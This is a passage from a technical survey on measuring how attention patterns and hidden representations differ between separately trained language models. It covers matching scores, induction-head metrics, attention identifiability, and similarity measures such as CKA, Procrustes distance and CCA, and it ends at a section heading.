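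Best-match scores also rise with the number of candidates. If the similarities between unrelated heads are normally distributed with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the best of 8 independent candidates will average about 0.64 and the best of 64 about 0.73. Bali and colleagues matched each head to its best counterpart in the same layer of another run, then repeated the search over all layers. The scores rose slightly, which they attribute simply to the larger pool. Best match, which they present as a way to avoid Hungarian matching, removes the dependence on head order but still allows several heads to share the same partner.

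Part of this inflation comes from choosing and scoring partners on the same data. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) chooses partners on one set of inputs and computes their similarity on another, so a partner that scored well by chance on the first set has no advantage on the second.

Another correction accounts for how high the score would be without any real correspondence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) does this for hidden representations by repeatedly shuffling the inputs of one model, so that each comparison involves two different inputs. A high percentile of the shuffled scores, such as the 95th, serves as a threshold τ. If the original score is s, the calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ. With s = 0.80 and τ = 0.60, it is 0.50. When the original score is the maximum of several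 scores, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also takes the maximum in each shuffle, so that the threshold reflects the same selection.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) warns that calibration can change the conclusion. If one pair of models has a similarity score of 0.80 and a threshold of 0.70, and another has 0.75 and 0.50, the first pair is more similar before calibration (0.80 against 0.75) but less similar afterwards (0.33 against 0.50). The calibrated score can also fall to zero for an excellent match between attention patterns. Two heads that always attend to the previous token have nearly the same pattern on any two texts of equal length, so shuffling the texts barely lowers their similarity. Calibrated scores are therefore best for heads that respond to content, and studies should report them alongside the original scores.

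### Scores for a known function

Matching is unnecessary if the question is whether both models have heads with a certain function. For induction heads, which continue repeated text, a common test uses random tokens so that a head can't score high by relying on words that often occur together. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) generated 50 random tokens, repeated the sequence four times, and measured how much weight each token gave to the tokens that had directly followed its earlier occurrences. A head's induction score, also called its prefix-matching score, is the average of these weights. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, about 3 per cent of the heads scored 0.3 or higher, and some reached 0.98.

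Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens, also repeated four times, and scored heads on two other functions. The previous-token score is the average weight on the preceding token in ordinary text. The copying score measures how strongly a head raises the probability of the tokens it attends to. Unlike the other scores, it depends on the value and output matrices.

Papers use the same name for different calculations. Take the sequence "k m r k m r" and a head that, at the second "k", gives the four visible tokens the weights (0.05, 0.80, 0.05, 0.10). The head's contribution to the score above is 0.80, the weight on the first "m". *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) defines the prefix-matching score as the weight on the first "k" itself, which is 0.05. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) counts only the token after the first occurrence, which makes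 a difference when a sequence repeats more than once. A head that divides 0.90 of its attention evenly among three earlier copies gets 0.90 if the code adds the weights, and 0.30 if it averages them or counts only the first. Olsson and colleagues corrected the wording of their own definition in September 2022. Researchers comparing curricula should use the same code for all models and publish it.

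The choice of test sequences also affects the measurement. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) found similar sets of high-scoring heads for three types of input, but the scores varied with the type.

A high induction score also describes only part of what a head does. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported replacing the attention scores of an induction head in a two-layer model with an idealised version. This version, which attended to exact matches and the first token, avoided about 65 per cent of the increase in loss that removing the head would cause. Including matches of two tokens in a row avoided another 10 per cent. Two models can therefore have equal induction scores and still differ in how their induction heads treat longer or approximate matches.

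### Choices that change the result

Many heads show their characteristic attention pattern only on certain inputs. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, found a BERT head in which direct objects attend to their verbs, while most other words attend to a separator token that marks the end of a passage. If only one of two models had such a head, sentences without direct objects could fail to show the difference. Random tokens are suitable for induction scores but not for a general comparison. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, fed random tokens to models trained on program code and saw few of the structures that appeared on real code. The held-out text from the previous section's protocol is a better choice for comparing curricula.

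Short texts make heads look more alike. With a causal mask, which hides later tokens, the first row of every pattern is 1 followed by zeros. If one head always attends to the current token and another always attends to the first token, their patterns agree only in that row. The cosine similarity of their complete patterns is then 1/n for a text of n tokens, which is 0.20 for 5 tokens and 0.02 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that the similarity between runs fell sharply as they lengthened their prompts from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute this to the greater variety of interactions between tokens, but the mask would contribute to the drop even without that variety.

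The causal mask also affects entropy. Each row has one more visible token than the last, so the maximum entropy rises from 2.30 nats in the tenth row to 4.61 in the hundredth. Dividing each row's entropy by the logarithm of its number of visible tokens makes rows of different lengths easier to compare. The zeros above the diagonal don't change the cosine similarity between two patterns, but they raise the ordinary correlation, so a correlation should include only visible positions.

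Trained language models also tend to put a lot of weight on the first token, whatever it is, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Value Residual Learning* (2024) reports that randomly initialised models don't show this concentration, and that it weakens and then increases again with depth. The separator plays a similar role in BERT. Clark and colleagues found that it received over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10, where an even spread would have given it about 1/64. Small changes in this weight hardly affected BERT's output, which supports their suggestion that heads attend to the separator when their function doesn't apply.

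Two attention rows can score as similar because both put most of their weight on a sink, even if they put the rest on entirely different tokens. For example, if the first token is the sink, the rows (0.90, 0.10, 0) and (0.90, 0, 0.10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and a total variation of 0.10. Removing the first token and rescaling the rest to sum to 1 gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a similarity of 0 and a total variation of 1. However, if the first token has 99.9 per cent of the weight, rescaling multiplies the other weights by a thousand, and the comparison may mostly reflect noise. A study can report the weight on the sink separately and count each rescaled row in proportion to the weight it had outside the sink.

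Averaging over heads before comparing two models removes the need to match their heads, but it can also hide differences between the models. If one model has heads with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other has two heads with (0.5, 0.5), both average to (0.5, 0.5), though no head in one resembles any head in the other. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between such averages. It uses the divergence between two models of the same size and structure that differ only slightly in training as a reference value. In a study of curricula, runs that differ only in their seed can provide this reference.

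The order of the steps also changes the entropy. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) calculates the entropy of each head and then averages the results, which gives 0 for the focused model and 0.693 for the other model. Averaging the weights first gives 0.693 for both. *Should We Attend More or Less?* (2023) averages the weights first and then applies another softmax, which flattens them further. Averaged weights of (0.90, 0.10) become (0.69, 0.31), for example, so entropies from the two papers are not comparable.

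Growth in the parameter norm also affects these measures, because it sharpens attention. In the previous section's example, where a head's query matrix grew by half, the total variation distance between the old and new rows is 0.12, and the entropy falls from 0.83 to 0.62 nats.

This can easily affect models matched on loss. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) examined 104 checkpoints of the 220-million-parameter version of T5, a Google language model, and found that its parameter norm grew in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps. If a model's query and key matrices grew at this rate and their inputs kept the same scale, its attention scores would rise by 25 per cent between steps 8,000 and 10,000. In the same example, this rise would produce a total variation of about 0.07 from extra training alone.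 The real figure will vary, and Merrill and colleagues expect the growth to depend heavily on the learning-rate schedule.

Their proof also shows that if all parameters keep growing at the same rate, each head approaches a limit in which it attends only to the highest-scoring position, or evenly to all positions tied for the highest score. In small language models that had come close to this limit, most heads attended either to about one position or to the whole visible text.

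A simple check is to multiply one model's attention scores by a constant before the softmax so that its average attention entropy equals the other model's. Any remaining differences can't come from a uniform difference in sharpness.

### A learned encoder of attention maps

Row distances are sensitive to exact position. If one head attends three tokens back and another four, the total variation between them is 1, the same as for heads with nothing in common. Katzy and colleagues developed a less position-sensitive method, which treats an attention pattern as an image and trains a neural network to recognise its features.

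AP-MAE is a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by reconstructing hidden parts of its input. Each input is the attention pattern of one head on exactly 256 tokens, divided into squares of 32 by 32 weights. The 28 squares above the diagonal are empty because of the causal mask, which leaves 36. The network hides half of these and predicts them from the others. To do this well, it has to learn the shapes that occur in attention patterns, such as diagonals, vertical stripes and blocks. After training, its encoder turns any pattern into a vector of 512 numbers.

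Katzy and colleagues take the logarithm of the attention weights before training because a few tokens get most of the weight in any head. Without this step, the reconstruction error would depend almost entirely on those tokens. A version trained on the original weights failed to reconstruct the hidden squares properly.

They trained separate encoders on patterns from three sizes of StarCoder2, a family of open models for program code, and tested each encoder on all three. The table gives the reconstruction losses, multiplied by 1,000:

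| Encoder trained on | Tested on 3B | Tested on 7B | Tested on 15B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 3B | 7.07 | 7.78 | 9.53 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 7.55 | 7.17 | 9.29 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 9.57 | 10.05 | 7.59 |

When an encoder is applied to a model it wasn't trained on, its loss is 7 to 40 per cent higher than that of the encoder trained on that model. Katzy and colleagues consider this a minor increase and point out that the differences are often within one standard deviation. That is a lenient test, though, because the standard deviation describes the spread between individual patterns, and the average loss over many patterns is much more precise. The encoders transfer well between the 3B and 7B models, but noticeably less well to or from the 15B model.

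The vectors also contain some information about the model's predictions. Katzy and colleagues grouped each head's patterns into clusters and trained a classifier to predict from the clusters alone whether the model's next token was correct. The classifier was right in 55 to 70 per cent of cases, depending on the task, on data where about half of the model's predictions were correct.

The study did not include a comparison of models trained on different curricula, and the encoder would need some changes to be used for one. Each cluster belongs to a single head in one model, so patterns from two models would have to be clustered together for their labels to be comparable. The encoder would also need equal numbers of patterns from both curricula, since it might otherwise represent one group less accurately. Similar square structures of different sizes ended up in separate clusters, although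 patterns with the same diagonal lines in different places ended up in the same one. All the training patterns came from Java code and from cases in which the model had predicted correctly, so the encoder's accuracy on ordinary prose is unknown.

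## Can models attend differently and compute the same thing?

An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, and different weights can give the same average. Suppose that two models each have a head that sees three tokens with the value vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). One head gives the tokens the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the other gives them (0.25, 0.25, 0.5):

0.5 × (2, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 2) + 0 × (1, 1) = (1, 1)

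0.25 × (2, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 2) + 0.5 × (1, 1) = (1, 1)

The total variation distance between the rows is 0.5, but later layers receive only the average, which is the same in both cases, so the difference can't affect their computations.

### When other weights give the same output

Let c be the list of changes in the weights, here (−0.25, −0.25, 0.5). The output stays the same if the changes satisfy two conditions:

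Σ cⱼ = 0 and Σ cⱼvⱼ = 0

The first condition keeps the sum of the weights at 1, and the second makes the changes cancel out in the average. If each value vector has dᵥ entries, the conditions give dᵥ + 1 linear equations, with one unknown for each token. A sequence of more than dᵥ + 1 tokens has more unknowns than equations, so a nonzero solution always exists. Brunner, Liu and colleagues used this argument in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) to prove that attention weights in such sequences are not identifiable, meaning the head's output doesn't determine them.

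The example above has exactly dᵥ + 1 tokens, so the proof doesn't cover it. The example works only because the third value lies halfway between the other two. If the third value were (0, 0), no other weights would give the same output. Adding a fourth token always makes other weights possible. For example, if the values are (2, 0), (0, 2), (0, 0) and (3, 1), changing the weights in the proportions −3, −1, 2 and 2 satisfies both conditions. The weights (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.30, 0.20) therefore both give (1.1, 0.7).

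No weight can fall below zero, which limits how far the weights can move without changing the output. In the four-token example, the first weight reaches zero when the total variation reaches 0.53. Brunner and colleagues note that softmax gives every visible token a positive weight, so the weights can always change at least slightly, but the possible change can be tiny if one token has nearly all the weight. If one token has a weight of 1, other weights give the same output only if some weighted average of the other tokens' values equals that token's value. A difference between two sharply focused heads is therefore harder to dismiss as having no effect on the output than a difference between two diffuse ones.

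BERT's heads have 64-entry value vectors, so the proof applies to texts of 66 tokens or more. For a text of 512 tokens, there are at least 447 independent ways to change a row without changing the output. In a language model with a causal mask and heads of the same size, the guarantee would start at the 66th row, because earlier rows have too few visible tokens.

The proof takes the value vectors as given and doesn't address whether the head's queries and keys can produce the other weights. For a fixed set of keys, the query alone determines the row of attention weights, so a query with few entries allows only a limited range of rows. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) therefore argues that identifiability depends on the size of both the keys and the values. Brunner and colleagues' result means that many different rows would give the same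 output, but it doesn't show that training will ever produce two of them.

### Brackets and balance

Bracket languages are simple enough that we can say precisely which attention patterns work. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* studies bounded Dyck languages, sets of correctly nested strings with several types of bracket and a limit on nesting depth. The model reads the beginning of a string and predicts the next bracket. After `([]`, it can open a new bracket or close the round one, but `]` would be an error.

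The usual program for this task keeps a list called a stack. It adds each opening bracket to the end of the list and removes it when its closing bracket appears, so the last bracket on the list is the next one to close. The corresponding attention pattern would put most of the weight on the last unmatched opening bracket, which is `(` in the example. Earlier researchers had found heads with stack-like patterns.

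Many other patterns also work. A completed pair such as `[]` has no bearing on what comes next, so its two brackets should cancel out in the head's output. Suppose a head always gives an opening bracket twice as much weight as its partner. If the partner's value vector is −2 times that of the opening bracket, the pair adds nothing to the output. For this to work throughout a string, the ratio between the two weights has to be the same at every closing bracket from which the head looks back. In terms of the scores before softmax, this means:

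score(opening bracket) − score(its partner) = constant

The constant can differ between types and depths of bracket, but not between the positions from which the head attends. The paper calls this the balance condition and proves that a model needs it to predict optimally on strings of every length. The proof inserts more and more copies of a matched pair of brackets into a string. If each copy leaves a remainder in the output, the remainders add up, and the normalisation step after the attention layer scales the total back to a fixed length. The information about the unmatched bracket then shrinks towards zero. The condition is also sufficient for optimal prediction, given suitable value vectors and a large enough feed-forward block.

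The theorem covers two-layer models with a "minimal" first layer, whose output at each position depends only on the type and depth of the bracket there. It also assumes a squared-error loss instead of the logarithmic loss that language models normally use. The restriction on the first layer does not weaken the main conclusion, because allowing other first layers can only add to the attention patterns that work.

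Even flat attention satisfies the condition, with a ratio of 1. Opening and closing brackets then need opposite values, as in the first section's counting model. When the researchers held all the attention weights equal and trained the rest of the model, it reached over 99 per cent accuracy.

A second theorem covers strings of limited length and models that are only close to optimal. In these models, a completed pair can leave a small remainder, whose maximum size is inversely proportional to the length of the string. For the kind of strings used in the paper's experiments, the theorem applies from a length of 33, where the loss must be within 10⁻³⁹ of the optimum. No trained model comes that close, so experiments are needed to find out what ordinary training produces.

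In the experiments, models with two layers and one head per layer learned from strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two types and a maximum depth of 4. All of them predicted at least 97 per cent of closing brackets correctly on strings like those in training, but most of their attention patterns were not stack-like. The paper measures the variation between two patterns by adding up the squared differences between their weights, and reports the average over 40 random starting points:

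| Model | Average variation |
|---|---|
| Standard, with position information | 2.20 |
| Standard, without position information | 2.27 |
| Minimal first layer | 0.24 |
| Random patterns, for comparison | 2.85 |

The trained models' patterns were nearly as different from each other as random patterns are. Fixing the first layer removed most of the variation, so that layer's output probably caused much of it. The figures come from a single string of 16 brackets, and the models had similar accuracy rather than strictly equal loss.

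The models did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. Among models with a minimal first layer, those that violated the balance condition more tended to be less accurate on long strings. The researchers added a penalty for any change in a model's output when they put a completed set of nested brackets in front of a string. Models trained with the penalty came closer to meeting the balance condition and were more accurate on long strings. The penalty directly rewards ignoring completed brackets, so it may have helped in ways other than through attention. Still, accuracy on long strings was associated with a relation between attention weights and values that a picture of the attention pattern wouldn't show.

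### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers had already argued about what attention weights mean in older models. In these models, a recurrent network read the text word by word in both directions and produced one vector per word. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of the vectors, and an output layer turned the average into a prediction. Researchers often presented the words with the most weight as the reason for the prediction.

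Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this by changing the attention weights of trained models and leaving everything else unchanged. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, then searched, separately for each text, for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For a negative film review, the model put most of its attention weight on "waste" and gave a score of 0.01, near the negative end of the scale. Weights concentrated on "was" gave essentially the same score, and shuffling the weights changed it by a median of only 0.006. For many texts, the search found weights whose Jensen–Shannon divergence from the originals was close to the maximum of 0.69.

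Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network was responsible. Its vector for each word can contain information about all the other words, so it may matter little which vectors the attention layer selects. When they replaced it with a simple network that processes each word separately, attention agreed much better with a measure of how strongly each word affected the prediction. On IMDb film reviews, the average rank correlation was about 0.65, compared with 0.37 for the recurrent model. Attention did matter for some recurrent predictions. When the model classified patients as diabetic from their hospital records, a few words were decisive, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

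Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this method gives the search too much freedom. An average IMDb review has 179 words, and the search could choose a new weight for each of them in order to preserve a single number. It could also choose weights that the model's own attention layer would never produce, a limitation that Jain and Wallace had acknowledged. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore ran experiments that varied other parts of the model:

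| Experiment | What could vary | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and Wallace's shuffling and search | The attention weights, separately for each text | All parameters and word vectors |
| Uniform attention | All parameters outside the attention layer | Equal weights for all words |
| Eight random seeds | The starting values, and so all the learned parameters | Model design, data and training objective |
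| Borrowed weights | The parameters of a simple network that sees each word on its own | Attention weights from another model |
| Trained adversary | All parameters of a second model, with a reward for attending differently | The first model, whose predictions the second had to copy |

With uniform attention, the model's F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded the two news datasets from the later experiments because a task that doesn't require attention can't show whether attention explains anything. Attention was similar across random seeds for short film reviews, but it varied considerably for records that the model classified as not diabetic. Some of the divergence that Jain and Wallace found in those records was therefore no greater than a new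 seed might produce.

Borrowed weights provided a test of whether attention picks out useful words. These are the F1 scores of the simple network on three of the tasks:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Short reviews | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
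| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights were the most useful and the adversary's were much less so, but on a fourth task, which involved types of anaemia, the two were equally useful. So the original weights usually contained information about word importance that the adversary's lacked. The adversary itself may still have predicted just as well, because it could use its weights together with its own word vectors.

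Of these experiments, the trained adversary comes closest to comparing two curricula, because it involves two complete models. On IMDb, an adversary with an F1 score of 0.906 matched the original (0.902), and its predictions differed by only 0.014 on average. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between their attention weights was 0.405. A stronger reward raised the divergence to 0.691, almost the maximum, while the F1 score fell only to 0.888. On the diabetes records, the F1 score was much lower, at 0.645, when the divergence was 0.693. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that attention is easy to manipulate in some tasks, although they consider Jain and Wallace's results exaggerated.

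Two later papers qualify the result in opposite directions. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that the adversary had to copy even the original model's mistakes, which may have pushed it towards similar attention. Models that match only in loss can make different mistakes, so their attention may differ more. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method failed to produce different attention for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. This is a reason not to generalise from text classification, although the failure of one training method doesn't prove that no such models exist. Ordinary training, with or without a curriculum, also doesn't reward different attention, so the adversary's attention may diverge more than is usual.

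### Taking the values into account

Multiplying attention weights by the size of the vectors they apply to gives a closer measure of what a head passes on. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring each token's contribution by ‖αf(x)‖, where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the token's value vector after the output matrix has transformed it. A token with a large weight but a tiny vector then contributes little.

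In the three-token example, the values have lengths of 2, 2 and 1.41. If the output matrix preserves these lengths, the contributions are (1, 1, 0) in one model and (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) in the other. Rescaled to sum to 1, they are (0.50, 0.50, 0) and (0.29, 0.29, 0.41), and the total variation between them is 0.41 instead of 0.50. The method removes only a small part of the difference because it uses only the vectors' lengths, while the cancellation depends on their directions.

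Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention, which removes the part of each row that the values cancel out. This part is the row's projection onto the space of all lists c for which Σ cⱼvⱼ = 0. In the example, this space consists of the multiples of (−1, −1, 2), and both rows become (0.33, 0.33, 0.33). For BERT, effective attention was identical to ordinary attention on texts shorter than 64 tokens, and the two became less correlated as texts grew longer. The high weight on the separator token in the middle layers disappeared in effective attention, which fits Clark and colleagues' finding that small changes in this weight hardly affected the output.

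Effective attention has a weakness of its own. Suppose that one head gives two tokens the weights (0.5, 0.5) and another gives them (0.25, 0.75). In the first model, their values are the single numbers 2 and 0, and in the second they are 4 and 0. Both heads output 1, because the second model makes up for a smaller weight with a larger value. Contributions weighted by size are the same in both models, but effective attention gives (0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0). The table shows half the sum of the absolute differences for each measure:

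| What is compared | Three-token example | Larger value, smaller weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Contributions weighted by size, rescaled | 0.41 | 0 |
| Effective attention | 0 | 0.125 |
| Head output | 0 | 0 |

Effective attention can also include negative weights, which are hard to interpret and rule out measures such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, use a slightly different projection that also keeps each row's sum at 1. They claim to prove that the new weights are never negative, but they can be. For example, if three tokens have the values −1, 0 and 1 and the weights 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the projection gives new weights of 0.76, 0.33 and −0.09.

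Comparing the outputs of two heads directly avoids these problems. But separately trained models can represent the same information in different coordinates, so the comparison needs a method that accounts for this. Even a real difference between two heads might not affect the models' predictions, because other heads or later layers can compensate for it.

### Heads that change roles

Different heads can also do the same job at different times in a single training run. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) examined checkpoints of Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training. In one task, the models had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once, in this case "Mary".

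By the end of training, the models solved this task in three steps. First, induction heads detected that "John" had already appeared, and in most of the models, heads that detect repeated tokens did so too. A second group of heads then used this information to steer attention away from "John". Finally, name-mover heads attended to "Mary" and copied it to the end of the sentence, while other heads lowered the probability of the repeated name.

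The heads that carry out these steps can change. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Another task requires the model to give a later year than the one in the sentence. For this, it relied on heads that raise the probability of the next item in a series. The main one, in layer 5, lost this function towards the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 became better at it. The model's performance on the tasks did not fall during these changes.

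Tigges and colleagues tested whether the method for the names task had changed too by disabling the heads for each step and measuring their share of the possible effect on the answer. The shares were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step. They remained stable in models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with no sharp shift when individual heads changed roles. Comparing the same head at two checkpoints could therefore show a large difference in attention even though the model still solved the task the same way. Searching for the best match within the same layer wouldn't always help, because the role in the years task moved from layer 5 to layer 11.

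The evidence that the method persisted comes from one simple task and one family of models. Tigges and colleagues worked out the three steps from a fully trained model and looked for them at earlier checkpoints, so their measures could miss a different method working alongside those steps. They expect that harder tasks may give different results because they allow more solutions.

### From a difference to a claim

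If two models process the same text and their heads have been suitably matched, different attention patterns mean that the matched heads score the tokens differently. If the difference between two curricula is also larger than the seed baseline, the curriculum has probably affected where the models attend. Researchers would have to compare the heads' outputs to show that it also changed what the heads contribute. To show that it changed how the models solve a task, they would have to intervene on the heads and measure the effect.

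Similar attention patterns don't show that two models do the same thing. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) investigates why a language model often uses a word despite an instruction not to. In the cases where most failures occurred, the model gave the forbidden word in the instruction an average attention weight of 0.011 when it failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The weight on "Do not" was 0.006 either way. These are averages over all heads and layers, so a few heads could still have behaved differently, but the overall distribution of attention didn't predict whether the model would follow the instruction.

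## How are internal representations compared?

A hidden representation is the vector that a model holds at some position after some layer, such as the residual stream at the last token of a text. Researchers can't subtract one model's vectors from another's, because separately trained models have no common coordinate system. Suppose that three texts produce these vectors:

| Text | Model A | Model B | A − B |
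|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−2, 0) |

Model B's vectors are model A's, rotated by 90 degrees. The distance between any two texts is therefore the same in both models, and, as Elhage and colleagues noted, rotating the vectors and weights together leaves the outputs unchanged. Subtracting one model's vectors from the other's still makes the models look very different, because the squared lengths of the differences add up to 8, twice the total for model A's own vectors.

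### What should a measure ignore?

To compare two models, researchers run both on the same n inputs and store the vectors in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each feature (an entry of the vector). They then centre each column by subtracting its mean.

A useful measure of similarity shouldn't change when one model's features are reordered or rotated together, or when all its vectors are scaled by the same factor. Researchers disagree about whether it should change under unequal scaling, such as doubling one feature and leaving the others alone. The next layer's weights can undo unequal scaling without affecting the output, which seems a good reason to ignore it.

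Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue that a comparison shouldn't ignore how much a representation varies in each direction. Networks that start from different random values vary most along similar directions, so the relative amounts of variation contain information. Stretching some features also affects how a network learns, while rotating them doesn't. They prove that a measure that ignores all invertible linear changes can't distinguish between representations with at least as many independent features as inputs. With 500 sentences and 768 features, for example, a linear map can usually turn either model's table of features into the other's, whatever the models have learned.

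### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two models arrange the same inputs. Its most common version, linear CKA, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Take three inputs and one centred feature per model, with values (−1, 0, 1) in one model and (−1, 1, 0) in the other. The dot product of the two columns is 1, and the dot product of each column with itself is 2, so

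CKA = 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.25

The correlation between the two features is 0.5, and CKA is its square, 0.25. With more features, the numerator of CKA is the sum of the squared dot products of every feature in one model with every feature in the other.

CKA can also be calculated from the similarities between inputs. XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of inputs in the first model, and YYᵀ does the same for the second. CKA is the cosine similarity between these two matrices. Rotating a model's features doesn't change any of the dot products, so the rotated models at the beginning of this section have a CKA of 1.

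### Procrustes distance and canonical correlation

Procrustes distance measures what remains after rotating one table to fit the other as closely as possible. Researchers usually first scale each table so that its squared entries add up to 1. The squared distance is then

d² = 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖\*

where ‖·‖\* is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the two tables share each direction. The squared distance is 0 for a perfect fit and 2 for tables with nothing in common. It is 1 for the two features with a correlation of 0.5.

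Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds one direction in each model's representation so that the inputs' positions along the two directions are as correlated as possible. It then finds further pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. To reduce the influence of small directions, the variant SVCCA discards the smallest components before the analysis, and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to directions that account for more of the original representation.

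The measures can disagree even in a very simple case. Suppose that models A and B share one large feature but have unrelated small ones:

| Input | A, large | A, small | B, large | B, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| 4 | −3 | −1 | −3 | 1 |

The next table gives the results and the effects of rotation and unequal stretching. The entries for Procrustes distance follow from its definition, and the others are from Kornblith and colleagues. Linear regression here means predicting A's features from B's.

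| Measure | Effect of rotation | Effect of unequal stretching | Result for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | None | Changes the score | 0.99 |
| Squared Procrustes distance | None | Changes the score | 0.20 |
| CCA, mean correlation | None | None | 0.50 |
| SVCCA, keeping 90% of the variance | None | None if the same components remain | 1.00 |
| PWCCA | Can change the score | Can change the score | 0.75 |
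| Linear regression, variance explained | None | None if only B changes | 0.90 |

These results are all correct. CKA is close to 1 because the large feature dominates the dot products, while CCA gives the small feature equal weight. But a CKA of 0.99 is misleading if the model needs the small feature for a task.

CKA can also be low when two models contain the same information. If model B had the same two features as model A but with the small one multiplied by 100, CKA would be only 0.11, although linear regression could predict each model's representations perfectly from the other's. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that a CKA near 1 guarantees a good Procrustes fit and good linear prediction, but that linear prediction can be perfect while CKA approaches zero.

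### Testing the measures against behaviour

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether these measures respond to changes that matter. They deleted principal components (independent directions of variation) from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest. At each stage, they trained a probe to tell from the remaining vectors whether a film review was positive. The probe's accuracy was 80 per cent at the start, and guessing would give 50 per cent. They counted a change as detectable once the distance from the original layer was larger than the distance between models with different random seeds.

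| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |

By this standard, CKA failed to detect the loss of more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing. PWCCA was the most sensitive, but a change of seed affected it more than a large change in depth. It put layer 7 of one BERT model further from layer 7 of another, trained with a different seed, than from any other layer of its own model.

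Ding and colleagues then took the most accurate model or layer as a reference, measured the distance from it to every other one, and calculated the rank correlation between this distance and the gap in accuracy. A correlation of 1 would mean that larger distances always went with larger gaps.

| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Film reviews, with a probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
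| Seed and deleted components | Film reviews, with a probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes distance was the most consistent measure, but all the measures did poorly in the last two rows. These rows are the closest to a comparison of curricula because the models had the same design but were pretrained separately. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models' accuracies may have varied too little for a strong correlation. A curriculum that changed accuracy more could therefore be easier to detect, but based on these results, CKA alone is weak evidence of a difference in OOD behaviour.

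*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to 24 measures, 14 network designs and seven datasets. Two of its six tests compare similarity with accuracy or individual predictions. The other four check measures against an expected pattern of similarity. In one of them, an artificial clue gives away the answer for some groups of networks but is less reliable for others. A good measure should show more similarity within groups than between them. Researchers could apply the same test to several runs of each curriculum.

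### Why CKA can mislead

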